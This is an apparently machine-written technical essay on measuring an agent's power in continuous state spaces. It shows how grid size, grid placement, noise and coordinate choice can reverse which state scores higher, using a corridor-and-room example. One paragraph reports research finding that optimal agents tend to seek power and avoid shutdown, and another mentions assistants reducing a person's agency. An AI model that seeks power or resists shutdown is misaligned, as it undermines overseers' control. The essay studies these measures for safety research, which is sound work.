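# Power Scores in Continuous State Spaces: Grid Resolution and the Choice of Measure

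## Power scores and what changes when states are continuous

A power score measures how much an agent can bring about from its current state. Some scores count the states the agent can reach. Others measure how much its choice of actions determines what its sensors later register, or how well it could pursue each of many possible goals. Researchers first developed most of these measures for worlds with a finite number of states, such as the squares of a board. A drone or a robot arm moves through a continuum of positions and speeds, where the finite definitions either no longer distinguish between states or no longer make sense. To get a usable score, the analyst has to add a grid, a way of measuring volume, a noise model or a probability distribution over goals. That choice can change which of two states gets the higher score.

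### A world with three states

The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and an agent that pursues R tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. The horizon is the number of steps one looks ahead.

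Suppose a robot can be in one of three states, a yard, a shed or a ditch. From the yard it can stay, roll into the shed or drop into the ditch. From the shed it can stay or slide into the ditch, but it cannot return to the yard. In the ditch it can only stay. Every action has one certain outcome. R gives 0.2 to the yard, 0.9 to the shed and 0.4 to the ditch, and γ is 0.9. The best policy from the yard is to enter the shed immediately and stay there, which yields 0.2 now and 0.9 at every later step. The discount factors of the later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ) = 9, so the total is 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.3. From the ditch the robot gets 0.4 at every step, for a total of 0.4/(1 − γ) = 4.

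### Three scores for finite worlds

The reachable set of a state contains the states the agent can reach from it within the horizon, and the simplest power score is the size of that set. For the robot, the score is 3 in the yard, 2 in the shed and 1 in the ditch. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a graded version, in which a state that takes longer to reach counts for less. Without that discount, and in a deterministic world, a state scores 1 if the agent can ever reach it and 0 if it cannot. The paper measures damage as the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. If the robot drops into the ditch when it could have waited in the yard, it loses two of the three states, so the measure is 2/3. If it enters the shed instead, the measure is 1/3.

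Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The input is a sequence of n actions, A, and the output is the sensor state S that follows. Write H for entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits; k equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ k. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of ( H(S) − H(S given A) )

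The maximum runs over every probability distribution p(a) over the agent's actions. In a deterministic world the actions determine the outcome, so H(S given A) is zero and only H(S) remains. The agent maximizes H(S) by making every reachable sensor state equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of those states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. They reproduce an early example, a 10 by 10 maze in which the agent can step in four directions or wait. Its empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst squares (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits in the best (46 reachable squares). On open ground the agent could reach 61 squares.

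These scores depend on the horizon as much as on the walls. With a single step, only the adjoining walls matter, so an agent locked in a room with walls one step away can score the same as an agent in an open field. With a hundred steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so all squares score the same. Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors, so a box that the agent can push but cannot perceive does not add to its empowerment.

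Average optimal value starts from goals. Write V(s, R) for the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain from state s under the reward function R; another name for this quantity is attainable utility. One then draws R at random from a reward measure, a probability distribution over reward functions, and takes the mean of V(s, R). Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, see two faults in that mean. It includes the reward of the current state, over which the agent has no control, and it tends to grow without bound as γ approaches 1. Their own score, which they call POWER, removes both:

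POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E( V(s, R) − R(s) )

Here E is the average over the reward measure. In their worked example, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot in the yard can go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total of its future rewards back to the reward for a single step. The largest of k such draws is k/(k + 1) on average, so POWER in the yard, where k = 3, is 3/4.

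| State | Reachable states | Empowerment (bits) | Average optimal value (γ = 0.9) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 3 | 1.58 | 7.25 | 0.75 |
| Shed | 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.67 |
| Ditch | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

All the columns rank the states in the same order, which is almost unavoidable in this world because the yard's options include the shed's and the shed's include the ditch's. When options don't nest like this, the scores can rank states differently, even with finitely many states. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) compare a state that has two reliable exits with a state that has three unreliable ones, from which the agent sometimes lands where it did not aim. The state with reliable exits has higher empowerment, but the state with unreliable exits has a higher expected return under random rewards.

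POWER and empowerment can also rank states in opposite orders. Suppose that an attempt at any of the three exits succeeds with probability 0.85 and otherwise ends at one of the other two, each equally likely, and that the agent then stays at the exit it reaches. Empowerment is 0.83 bits with these three exits and exactly 1 bit with two certain exits. With the same uniform rewards as before, POWER is 0.69 with the three exits and 0.67 with the two.

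Safety researchers use these scores partly to restrain agents. Krakovna and colleagues, and Turner (2022) in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, penalise an agent for changing what it could still reach or achieve, so that it does not damage things its designers forgot to mention. Turner and colleagues use POWER to make claims about power-seeking precise, and prove that in finite worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) treats a drop in a person's empowerment as a sign that an AI assistant has reduced that person's agency.

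### What fails on a continuum

When the robot's state is a point on a floor, counting states no longer works, because a patch the size of a coin contains uncountably many points, as many as the whole building. Adding randomness does not solve the problem. If the wheels slip and the robot lands somewhere in a region around its target, the probability of landing on any exact point is zero, so every point it was not already on has a reachability of zero. Ji and colleagues note that hitting time, the time an agent takes to arrive at a given state, is likewise no longer well defined in a continuous space, because an exact hit has probability zero. The average over all states in the side-effects penalty also fails, because there is no finite number of states to divide by.

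Empowerment fails in the opposite direction. Daubt and Redder (2026) point out in *C-STEP*, a paper on safe navigation for mobile robots, that empowerment is infinite at every state of a deterministic continuous system. The yard and the shed would again have equal scores, both infinite.

Average optimal value is hard to extend to continuous states because it treats every reward function as equally likely. In a world of three states, a reward function is a list of three numbers. If each number lies between 0 and 1, the list is a point in a cube, from which one can draw uniformly. On a floor, the list needs an entry for every point. Drawing those entries independently produces functions that are continuous nowhere, so the reward at one spot carries no information about the reward at nearby spots. Few goals that anyone would give a robot look like that. If the functions must be smooth, "uniform"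 loses its plain meaning, because spaces of functions have infinitely many dimensions and no standard counterpart of volume.

Even with finitely many states, POWER is sensitive to the choice of reward measure. Turner and colleagues note that if the measure is concentrated on the single goal of being in a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. They address this by permuting which states get which rewards and asking whether one state has at least as much POWER as another under most of the permuted measures. This comparison counts finitely many permutations, but a continuous state space has infinitely many. They write that their results "only apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs", though they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

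Researchers can adapt power scores to continuous states in four ways. The first is to divide the space into a grid of cells with side ε, which makes the number of states finite but requires choosing ε and where the grid lines fall. The second is to replace the count of states with a length, area or volume, which requires a base measure, a rule that assigns sizes to regions. Daubt and Redder do this by redefining the empowerment of a deterministic agent as the logarithm of the volume of its reachable set. Krakovna and colleagues, who work with finite states, suggest a similar idea for future work, in which some states get more weight than others in the average.

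Adding noise to the outcomes limits how much information the channel can carry without changing the definition of empowerment, but one must then specify how much noise there is and how large the actions can be. Average optimal value can be defined using a measure over reward functions on the continuous space, but choosing that measure also determines how quickly rewards vary from place to place. A real system sometimes provides the missing information, such as a sensor's known error, but a simulator with exact dynamics does not.

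### Scores and rankings

An adjustment can change the scores of states without changing their ranking (which of two states scores higher). For example, converting empowerment from bits to nats (units based on the natural logarithm) multiplies every value by 0.693, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Taking the logarithm of a count also preserves the order of any two states.

The choice between the count and its logarithm matters more when comparing actions with uncertain results. If one action leads to a state with 4 reachable states, and another leads with equal chances to a state with 1 or a state with 8, the gamble has the higher average count (4.5 to 4) but the lower average logarithm (1.5 bits to 2). Turner and colleagues compare actions by the expected POWER of the next state, so the scale of their score matters as well as the order in which it ranks states.

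Scale also matters when a score enters an agent's reward. Krakovna and colleagues subtract β times their damage measure from the task reward, so doubling the measure has the same effect as doubling β. Daubt and Redder multiply the task reward by log(c × volume), where c is a safety coefficient and the volume is that of the collision-free reachable set. Changing c adds the same constant to every state's score, so the states keep the same ranking. Even so, their simulated drone succeeded 99% of the time on 100 obstacle maps with c = 0.5, 92% with c = 1 and 89% with c = 10, compared with 82% without the empowerment term. With so few maps, the gap between 92% and 89% may be chance, but the ten-point gap between c = 0.5 and c = 10 is less likely to be.

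A ranking reversal is more serious. It occurs when a change of resolution, noise, units or measure swaps which of two states scores higher. Moving from one state to the other then counts as a gain in power under one setting but not under another, although nothing about the agent or its surroundings has changed. A score's refinement limit is the value or ranking it approaches, if there is one, as the cells shrink and ε goes to zero. The ranking can settle even if the score grows forever.

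### A rectangle and a square

Reversals require reachable sets of different shapes, such as a long thin rectangle and a square. Let the states be points of a plane with coordinates x and y. From state A, the agent can move in one step to any point of a rectangle 8 units long and 0.5 units high, which runs from −4 to 4 in x and from −0.25 to 0.25 in y. From state B, it can move in one step to any point of a 3 by 3 square, which runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in both x and y. The agent lands exactly on the point it chooses and stays there.

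A is like a door to a narrow corridor, and B is like a door to a small room. Neither set contains the other, because the corridor extends 2.5 units beyond the room at each end and the room extends 1.25 units beyond the corridor above and below. An agent does better from A if its goal lies far along x, and better from B if its goal lies well off the axis. The agent never moves again after landing, so any horizon of one step or more gives the same two landing sets, and neither the horizon nor the discount factor affects the comparison. The POWER of A or B is the best reward available in its set, averaged over the reward measure.

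## Counting reachable cells on a grid

On a grid, all the points in a cell count as one state, and the definitions for finite worlds apply without change. Control engineers call the procedure cell mapping. Wang, Wang and Guo (2007), in *Cell mapping description for digital control system with quantization effect*, trace it to work by C. S. Hsu in the 1980s and use it to analyse controllers with limited precision.

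One divides each axis into intervals of width ε and numbers them, so that a list of integers identifies each cell. Simple cell mapping then applies the system's rule of motion to the centre of each cell for one time step and records the cell where the centre lands as the only successor. The points of a cell seldom all land in the same cell, so generalised cell mapping instead records the share of the cell's volume that ends up in each successor and treats these shares as probabilities. Repeating this for every action gives a finite MDP, in which one can count reachable states, compute empowerment or solve for optimal policies.

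### The corridor and the room in cells

A leads to the 8 by 0.5 corridor and B to the 3 by 3 room. Count a cell as reachable if the landing set overlaps it by more than a shared edge, and for now let the grid start at the lower left corner of each set. The counts are then

cells(A) = ⌈8/ε⌉ × ⌈0.5/ε⌉

cells(B) = ⌈3/ε⌉ × ⌈3/ε⌉

where ⌈z⌉ means z rounded up to a whole number.

| Cell size ε | Cells from A | Cells from B | Area of A's cells | Area of B's cells |
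|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 27 | 9 |
| 2.8 | 3 | 4 | 23.5 | 31.4 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 4 | 16.2 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 | 4 | 9 |

At ε = 3, A scores three times as high as B, and at ε = 0.5 it scores less than half as high. The corridor has an area of 4, but each cell in the coarsest grid is 3 units high, six times the corridor's height. The room fills its single cell exactly. As the cells get smaller, the corridor is overcounted less, and at ε = 0.5 its cells cover exactly its area.

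The ranking switches more than once as the grid gets finer. At ε = 2.8, the room is slightly too large for one cell, so it counts as four and overtakes the corridor. At ε = 1.8 the corridor leads again. The room has more cells at every size only when ε is below 1.5. The ranking can therefore be the same at two neighbouring resolutions and reverse at the next. Empowerment has the same reversals because here it is the logarithm of the count. At the coarsest size it is 1.58 bits for the corridor and 0 for the room, and at the finest it is 4 bits for the corridor and 5.17 for the room.

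Although counting every cell that overlaps the landing set exaggerates the size of thin sets, counting only cells whose centres lie in the set can miss them entirely. At ε = 3, the room still has one cell under the centre rule, but the corridor has none because the cell centres are 1.5 units above its lower edge.

A fine grid would avoid much of this, but it soon requires too much computation. Halving ε doubles the number of cells along every axis, which multiplies the total by 128 in a seven-dimensional problem such as the aircraft-perching example in *High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control using Continuous Tensor Decompositions* (Gorodetsky, Karaman and Marzouk, 2016). With 100 points per axis, such a problem already has 10¹⁴ cells. Coarse cells are therefore common in the high-dimensional problems where nobody can check the result by drawing the reachable set.

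### Where the lines fall

Starting a new grid at the corner of each set makes counting easy, but an analyst would normally lay one grid over the whole space. The scores then depend on the position of the grid lines as well as their spacing. With ε still at 1 and lines at the whole numbers in both directions, the corridor straddles the line y = 0 and takes up two rows of eight cells, while the room takes up four rows of four, so both score 16. Shifting the grid by half a unit in both directions gives 9 for each.

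Shifting the grid in only one direction breaks the tie. With vertical lines at whole numbers and horizontal lines halfway between whole numbers, A has 8 cells and B has 12. If the vertical lines are shifted by half a unit instead, A has 18 and B has 12. The ranking can therefore reverse at a fixed resolution just because the grid has moved by half a cell.

Salge and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 units. Rounding each position to the nearest integer gives its bin. From 1.0, a step in either direction leaves the agent in the bin for 1. From 1.5, a step left takes it to 1.3, in the bin for 1, and a step right takes it to 1.7, in the bin for 2. Its empowerment is therefore zero at 1.0 and 1 bit at 1.5, although it can move equally freely at both points.

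A longer horizon can reverse this artefact. In three steps from 1.0, the agent can reach positions from 0.4 to 1.6 in increments of 0.2, which fall in the bins for 0, 1 and 2. From 1.5 it can reach positions from 0.9 to 2.1, which fall in only two bins, so 1.0 now has the higher score. On a line, two such positions never differ by more than one bin, so the effect on the score shrinks as the horizon grows. An agent that already reaches 20 bins gains just 0.07 bits from another. In the plane, a badly placed grid line can add an entire row of cells, which doubles the count for a corridor one cell high.

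### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The grids so far use uniform binning, in which every bin has the same width. If the data cluster in a small part of the range, a few bins contain almost all the observations, and differences within those bins disappear. The alternative is to adjust the widths so that each bin receives about the same number of observations. Salge and colleagues call this Max-Entropy binning, because an even spread over the bins has the highest entropy.

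Salge and colleagues warn against adapting the bins to each state separately, and recommend fixing them in advance using data from the whole context in which scores will be compared. In the running example, if one divides the landing points from A into ten equally full bins and then does the same for B, both states score log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, whatever the shapes of their landing sets.

That makes the scores comparable, but they now depend on where the data came from. Suppose the recorded landing points are spread evenly over each set, and we pool them and cut each axis into 16 bins with equal numbers of points. If half the points come from A, the corridor overlaps 160 of the 256 cells and the room overlaps 192. If three quarters come from A, the corridor overlaps 224 and the room 160. More visits to the corridor put more bins at its height, so the grid is finer where A's landing set lies.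 An agent that explores one part of its world more thoroughly could therefore raise the scores there without gaining any new abilities.

They also warn about sparse samples. Suppose four actions each send the agent to one of 100 bins at random. Empowerment is zero because the choice of action makes no difference. But with only one trial per action, there is a 94% chance that the four outcomes fall in different bins, and the estimate would then be 2 bits, as if each action reliably had its own result. When the bins are very fine, this can happen at every state, and then every state scores the logarithm of the number of actions. The method does work with enough samples and suitable bins. Salge and colleagues give a simple pendulum as an example, though they note that the method is usually slow.

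In a deterministic world, small samples cause the opposite error. There one trial is enough to establish that an outcome is reachable, but cells that no trial happens to hit are missing from the count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, estimate how many of K reachable states a random sample of m action sequences will find:

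expected number found = K − Σ (1 − p(s))^m

where p(s) is the chance that a random sequence leads to state s, and the sum runs over all K states. They tested several distributions over ten reachable states. When all ten were equally likely, well under 50 samples gave a good estimate. When one state had a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, far more were necessary; by the formula, 100 samples find only 6.7 of the ten on average.

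At ε = 0.5, the corridor has 16 reachable cells and the room has 36, but ten landing points drawn uniformly from each set would hit only 7.6 and 8.8 cells on average. A hundred points would hit almost 16 and about 34. So if an analyst refines the grid without taking more samples, the sampled counts will show less of the larger set's lead.

### How a grid changes the motion

In the running example the agent jumps once and stays where it lands, so the grid affects only the count. If the agent moves repeatedly, the grid can also change where it ends up. Suppose an agent starts at the centre of a cell of side 1 and moves 0.2 units to the right at each step. Under simple cell mapping, the agent is returned after each step to the centre of whichever cell it landed in. A move of 0.2 units keeps it in the same cell, so it returns to the same centre every time and never leaves the cell. Without the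 grid, it would travel 2 units in ten steps.

Wang and colleagues give an example from digital control. A system multiplies its state by 0.625 at each step, so the state should shrink towards zero from any starting value. If the controller can store only multiples of 0.125, a state that starts at 0.875 moves to 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and then 0.125, where it stays because 0.625 × 0.125 is about 0.078, which rounds back up to 0.125. A count of reachable cells on this grid would therefore exclude zero.

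Even ordinary computer arithmetic has a grid, because floating-point numbers have gaps between them. Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026), in *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, analyse sums that stop growing because each new term is less than half the gap at the current total. A shorter time step makes this worse, because it shrinks the increments but not the gaps. They describe a 16-bit simulation of a point that should trace a circle. Shorter time steps improve its path at first, but below a certain threshold it traces an octagon. For the heat equation, *Effects of round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding* (2020) shows that a short enough time step can leave the computed temperatures stuck at their starting values.

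One remedy is to keep the exact position and use the grid only to identify which cell it is in. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, did this for a simulated ball in a maze. The ball moves about 0.0024 units per physics step and the cells are 0.25 units wide, so it takes roughly a hundred steps to cross one. Because a single step would almost never change the cell, they repeat each action until the cell changes, up to a limit of 200 steps in training and 100 in testing.

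Another remedy is to round at random. If the target lies between two grid points, the agent goes to one of them, with a probability proportional to how close the target is to that point. For a step of 0.2 on a unit grid, it moves one whole cell with probability 0.2 and stays put with probability 0.8. Generalised cell mapping gives the same probabilities, since a shift of 0.2 carries a fifth of each cell into the next. The errors no longer all point in the same direction. *Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology* (2026) compares them to a random walk with mean zero, and recommends this kind of rounding so that a simulation's clock still advances when time increments are small.

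The average distance is now correct, at 10 × 0.2 = 2 cells after ten steps. But the grid has added a variance of 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, where the true motion has none. The agent is exactly 2 cells away only 30% of the time, and 11% of the time it has not moved.

This noise affects both reachability and empowerment. After ten steps the agent could be anywhere from 0 to 10 cells away, so a count of all possible cells gives 11, although the true motion reaches only one. Now suppose the agent can move 0.2 left, move 0.2 right or stay put. With exact motion and sensors, the three actions have three distinct results, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. Snapping to the centre reduces it to zero. With random rounding it is 0.22 bits, because most attempts to move have no visible effect.

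The amount of noise also depends on how far the agent can jump in one step. Moving two cells with probability 0.1 has the same mean as moving one cell with probability 0.2, but the variance after ten steps is 3.6 instead of 1.6. *Mean-Variance Type Controls Involving a Hidden Markov Chain* (2014) uses moves between neighbouring cells to avoid this "numerical noise" or "numerical viscosity", which gets worse in higher dimensions.

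### Matching the time step to the cell size

Harold Kushner and Paul Dupuis's Markov chain approximation method sets a condition under which the artificial noise disappears as the grid gets finer. Suppose that under a given action the true system drifts with velocity b and that random disturbances add variance σ² per unit of time. Let Δt be the time that one move on the grid represents. The grid model is locally consistent if, as ε and Δt go to zero,

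(mean of one move) / Δt → b

(variance of one move) / Δt → σ²

In several dimensions, b is a vector and a covariance matrix replaces the variance. The moves must also become arbitrarily short, as *The effects of random and seasonal environmental fluctuations on optimal harvesting* (2021) states.

The agent that snaps back to its cell centre has the wrong mean displacement, which is zero however short the time step. Random rounding gives the correct mean, but with unit cells and a unit time step it adds variance at a rate of 0.16 per unit of time, when the true rate is zero. Shortening the time step to 0.1 without changing the cells raises the rate to 0.196, so the cells have to shrink as well.

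One construction that satisfies the condition, which Gorodetsky and colleagues use in their examples, lets the grid determine the time step. In one dimension, the agent always moves to a neighbouring cell, and

probability of moving right = (ε b⁺ + σ²/2) / (ε|b| + σ²)

Δt = ε² / (ε|b| + σ²)

where b⁺ is b if the drift is to the right and zero otherwise. For the agent that moves 0.2 units per unit of time without noise, on unit cells, Δt is 5 and the probability of moving right is 1. It crosses one cell every five time units and is exactly 2 cells away after ten. If σ is zero, halving the cells halves the time step. If noise dominates the drift, halving the cells divides the time step by four, which adds to the cost of a fine grid.

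The time step can vary from place to place. *An Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2012) gives each state its own holding time, chosen together with the transition probabilities. Cells of unequal width, such as equal-count bins, also need different transition probabilities. *Nonuniform-Grid Markov Chain Approximation of Continuous Processes with Time-Linear Moments* (2025) derives, for such grids, probabilities that make the mean and variance grow in proportion to time at specified rates.

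Local consistency still leaves artefacts at any fixed cell size. In two dimensions, the construction that Gorodetsky and colleagues use allows moves only along the axes. An agent heading diagonally has to move right or up with equal probability. On unit cells, a trip that should end 10 units right and 10 units up takes 20 moves, and its horizontal distance has a standard deviation of 2.2 units. The same agent could travel along an axis with no error. A corridor parallel to the grid would therefore look easier to follow than an identical one at 45 degrees.

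The discount factor has to change with the time step too. Rangarajan and Rao use a factor of 0.95 per change of cell, so a reward 12 cells away keeps 54% of its value. Halving the cell width would make the same trip 24 cells long, and the reward would keep only 29%. Average optimal value would then fall merely because the grid was finer. Gorodetsky and colleagues avoid this by setting γ = exp(−βΔt), where β is a fixed discount rate per unit of time.

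Kushner and Dupuis prove that, with these adjustments and some technical assumptions about the dynamics and costs, the optimal values on the grid converge to those of the continuous problem. This supports using grids for attainable utility, which measures how well an agent can do at a specified goal. The result does not extend to a count of reachable cells, which depends directly on ε and weights a cell the same whether the agent can reach it reliably or only through a series of favorable roundings.

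### Grids that belong to the sensor

Some systems have a built-in grid. Wang and colleagues list encoders that report a motor's angle in fixed increments, gauges that register fluid level only at certain heights, and transport systems that locate a vehicle only when it passes a marker. Analogue-to-digital converters also have a fixed number of levels. If an agent really perceives its position only to the nearest integer, Salge and colleagues accept the difference between 1.0 and 1.5 as real, because the agent can choose what its sensor will register next at 1.5 but not at 1.0.

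The same applies to the corridor and the room. If the agent's position sensor has square cells of side 3, with boundaries at −1.5 and 1.5 on both axes, A leads to three different readings and B to just one. A then has the higher empowerment, even though its landing set has less than half the area. The analyst cannot choose the cell size or shift the lines, because the hardware fixes both.

An agent with a coarse sensor can still move in steps smaller than a grid cell. The agent that moves 0.2 units per step covers 2 units in ten steps, though its reading changes only once every five steps. A model should therefore track the exact position and apply the grid only to what the agent perceives.

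Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows where it is within a cell. Salge, Glackin and Polani note in their 2014 paper that information about the starting state can raise empowerment but never lower it. Suppose the agent that can move 0.2 left, move 0.2 right or stay put is equally likely to be anywhere in a unit cell. If it knows its exact position, it has 1 bit of empowerment within 0.2 of either boundary and none elsewhere, which averages 0.4 bits. If it knows only its cell, each attempt to move changes the reading with probability 0.2. Random rounding produced the same probabilities, so its empowerment is again 0.22 bits. For an agent that knows only its cell, the noise in generalised cell mapping correctly describes its uncertainty about the result of its next step.

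## Measuring reachability by volume and distance

An analyst can also measure reachability without cells, by the area of the reachable set or by how close the agent can get to a target. Area depends on the choice of coordinates, and closeness depends on how distance is defined.

### Arriving within a tolerance

A hovering drone that a gust has pushed off its spot, like the robot whose wheels slip, has no chance of returning to the exact point. If it flies back with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres in each horizontal direction, it has an 86% chance of ending within a metre of the old spot and a 2% chance of ending within 10 centimetres. A door that swings back against its stop can return to an exact position, but most continuous motion has nothing to halt it at an exact point.

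This breaks the side-effects penalty that Krakovna and colleagues propose. Let R(x; z) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching state z from state x. In a world with N states, their relative reachability penalty for being in state s when the baseline is s′ is

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

where the sum runs over all states z. On a continuum the sum becomes an integral against a base measure μ, and the total size μ(S) of the state space replaces N:

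d(s, s′) = (1/μ(S)) × ∫ max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 ) dμ(z)

If the state space has infinite size, one has to drop the division or choose a base measure with a finite total.

When the agent lands exactly where it aims, the integral can be used unchanged. The corridor and the room overlap in a strip 3 units long and 0.5 high, with an area of 1.5. Before the division by μ(S), the penalty is therefore 2.5 for moving from A to B (the rest of the corridor) and 7.5 for moving from B to A (the rest of the room). The move from A to B is penalized even though it raises the reachable area from 4 to 9, because the formula counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues intend this. They point out that empowerment can stay the same when an action makes one state reachable and another unreachable, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some damage.

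With noise, R(x; z) is zero for every z except x itself. A single point adds nothing to the integral, so the penalty is zero whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues also test a simpler penalty, one minus the reachability of the baseline state, which instead stays at its maximum of 1 unless the agent is exactly at the baseline.

The remedy is to count z as reached if the agent gets within some distance r of it. For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a softer rule in which a state at distance δ from z counts as a partial arrival worth exp(−δ). The reachability of z is then the highest expected value of exp(−δ) that a policy can attain in the long run. If δ is zero for identical states and infinite for all others, this definition reduces to exact reachability.

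The tolerance can reverse the ranking. A tolerance of r adds a margin of width r around each landing set, which gives areas of

A: 4 + 17r + πr²

B: 9 + 12r + πr²

The numbers 17 and 12 are the perimeters. The room leads if r is below 1, the two tie at 1, and the corridor leads above 1 because its perimeter is longer. The exponential rule has no explicit tolerance, but the unit of distance acts as one. Integrating exp(−δ) over the whole plane gives 27.3 for both A and B if δ is in the units of the example. Halving the unit puts the room ahead, and doubling it puts the corridor ahead.

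The result also depends on the metric. If errors in y count double, the margin above and below each set is half as wide as the margin at its ends, and the room leads by exactly 5 at every tolerance.

One can also score the distance itself. Kang and Xu (2018), in *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization*, define the "ambiguity in control" as the distance from a target to the nearest state the system can reach, and take the worst case over a region of targets. If the targets fill an 8 by 3 box that just contains both landing sets, the worst-case distance is 1.25 units for the corridor and 2.5 for the room, so A does better. If they fill an 8 by 8 box, the distances are 3.75 for the corridor and 3.54 for the room, so B does better. The region of targets plays much the same role here as the base measure does in the integral.

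Computing reachability involves a similar choice. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing all pairs of states is impractical beyond small gridworlds, and suggest using a set of representative states. In a continuous state space, the density of those representatives becomes the base measure. If they are the states the agent has visited, regions it visits often count for more, as with equal-count bins.

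### Volume and the choice of coordinates

The ranking by volume, at least, does not depend on the choice of units. Multiplying every state by a fixed invertible matrix M multiplies every volume by |det M|, the absolute value of its determinant. Zhao (2017) proves this rule in *On Controllable Abundance Of Saturated-input Linear Discrete Systems* for the polyhedra that arise as reachable sets. Switching x from metres to centimetres turns the areas 4 and 9 into 400 and 900. Rotating or slanting the axes also preserves the ranking. Under all these changes, the logarithm of the volume, which Daubt and Redder use as a form of empowerment, changes only by a constant.

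A nonlinear change of coordinates gives no such protection. Suppose one agent can end with any sum of money from 1 to 2, and another with any sum from 10 to 12. Measured in currency, their ranges are 1 and 2, so the second agent has more power. Measured in the natural logarithm of currency, they are

ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69

ln 12 − ln 10 = 0.18

and the first agent has more. Neither agent has gained or lost an option. The logarithm stretches the scale by a factor of 1/m around a sum m, so a unit of currency near 1 counts ten times as much as one near 10.

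In several dimensions, the local stretching factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. A set's volume in the new coordinates is the integral of this factor over the set. Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing a base measure, and a set scores well if it lies where the coordinates are stretched.

A change of variable can reverse the ranking of the corridor and the room. Suppose x is a velocity, and the analyst instead records the drag it causes, which grows with the square of the velocity and keeps its sign. The corridor's extent along this axis increases from 8 to 32, and the room's from 3 to 4.5. The areas become 16 and 13.5, so A now has the higher score.

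Measuring money in units of currency suits an agent that will buy things at fixed prices, while measuring the logarithm of money suits an agent that cares about percentage growth. The agent can bring about the same outcomes under either measure, so the choice between them has to depend on what the agent might want.

### The controllability Gramian

Control engineers have studied reachable volumes mainly for linear systems,

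dx/dt = Fx + Gu

where x is a list of n state variables, u is the input and F and G are fixed matrices. The energy of an input is the integral of its square over time. Starting from the origin, the least energy that takes the system to x in time h is xᵀW⁻¹x, where ᵀ marks a transpose and W is the controllability Gramian:

W = ∫₀ʰ exp(Ft) G Gᵀ exp(Fᵀt) dt

The states reachable with at most one unit of energy form an ellipsoid. Its half-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W, and its volume is c√(det W), where c is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. *Extension of Controllability Score to Infinite-Dimensional Systems* (Nakabe and Sato, 2025) uses this volume as one score and the average energy needed to reach a random point on the unit sphere as another. That average is the trace of W⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by n.

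The volume of the reachable set cannot rank the states of a single linear system. Nguyen, Orndorff and colleagues (2026) note in *Reachability-Based Design Optimization for Aircraft Maneuverability* that changing the starting state only shifts the set. Gramian scores therefore compare systems, such as two designs or two motor placements. Comparing states of a nonlinear system requires approximating the motion around each state with its own linear system.

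Engineers also use the trace of W, which is the sum of the squared half-axes, and the smallest eigenvalue, which is the square of the shortest half-axis. Kang and Xu show that the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue is the energy needed to reach the hardest point at unit distance. The table compares the largest ellipse that fits in the corridor, the largest circle that fits in the room, and an ellipse for a corridor 2 units high.

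| Set | Half-axes | Area | Trace of W | Smallest eigenvalue | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 and 0.25 | 3.1 | 16.1 | 0.06 | 8.0 |
| Room | 1.5 and 1.5 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| Higher corridor | 4 and 1 | 12.6 | 17 | 1 | 0.53 |

The original corridor scores higher than the room on the trace because its one long axis outweighs everything else. The room scores better on area, the smallest eigenvalue and average energy (where less is better). The higher corridor scores better than the room on area but worse on the smallest eigenvalue and average energy.

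Only the ranking by area always stays the same when the units change. Suppose both coordinates are in centimetres and the analyst converts y to millimetres. The areas of the original corridor and the room both grow tenfold, so their ranking is unchanged. But the traces become 22 for the corridor and 227 for the room, so the room now ranks higher by trace. The smallest eigenvalues become 6.25 and 2.25, and the average energies 0.11 and 0.22, so the corridor now ranks higher on both. The rankings by trace, smallest eigenvalue and average energy depend on the unit of distance used in each direction, but the ranking by volume does not.

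### Limits on inputs, and a wing design

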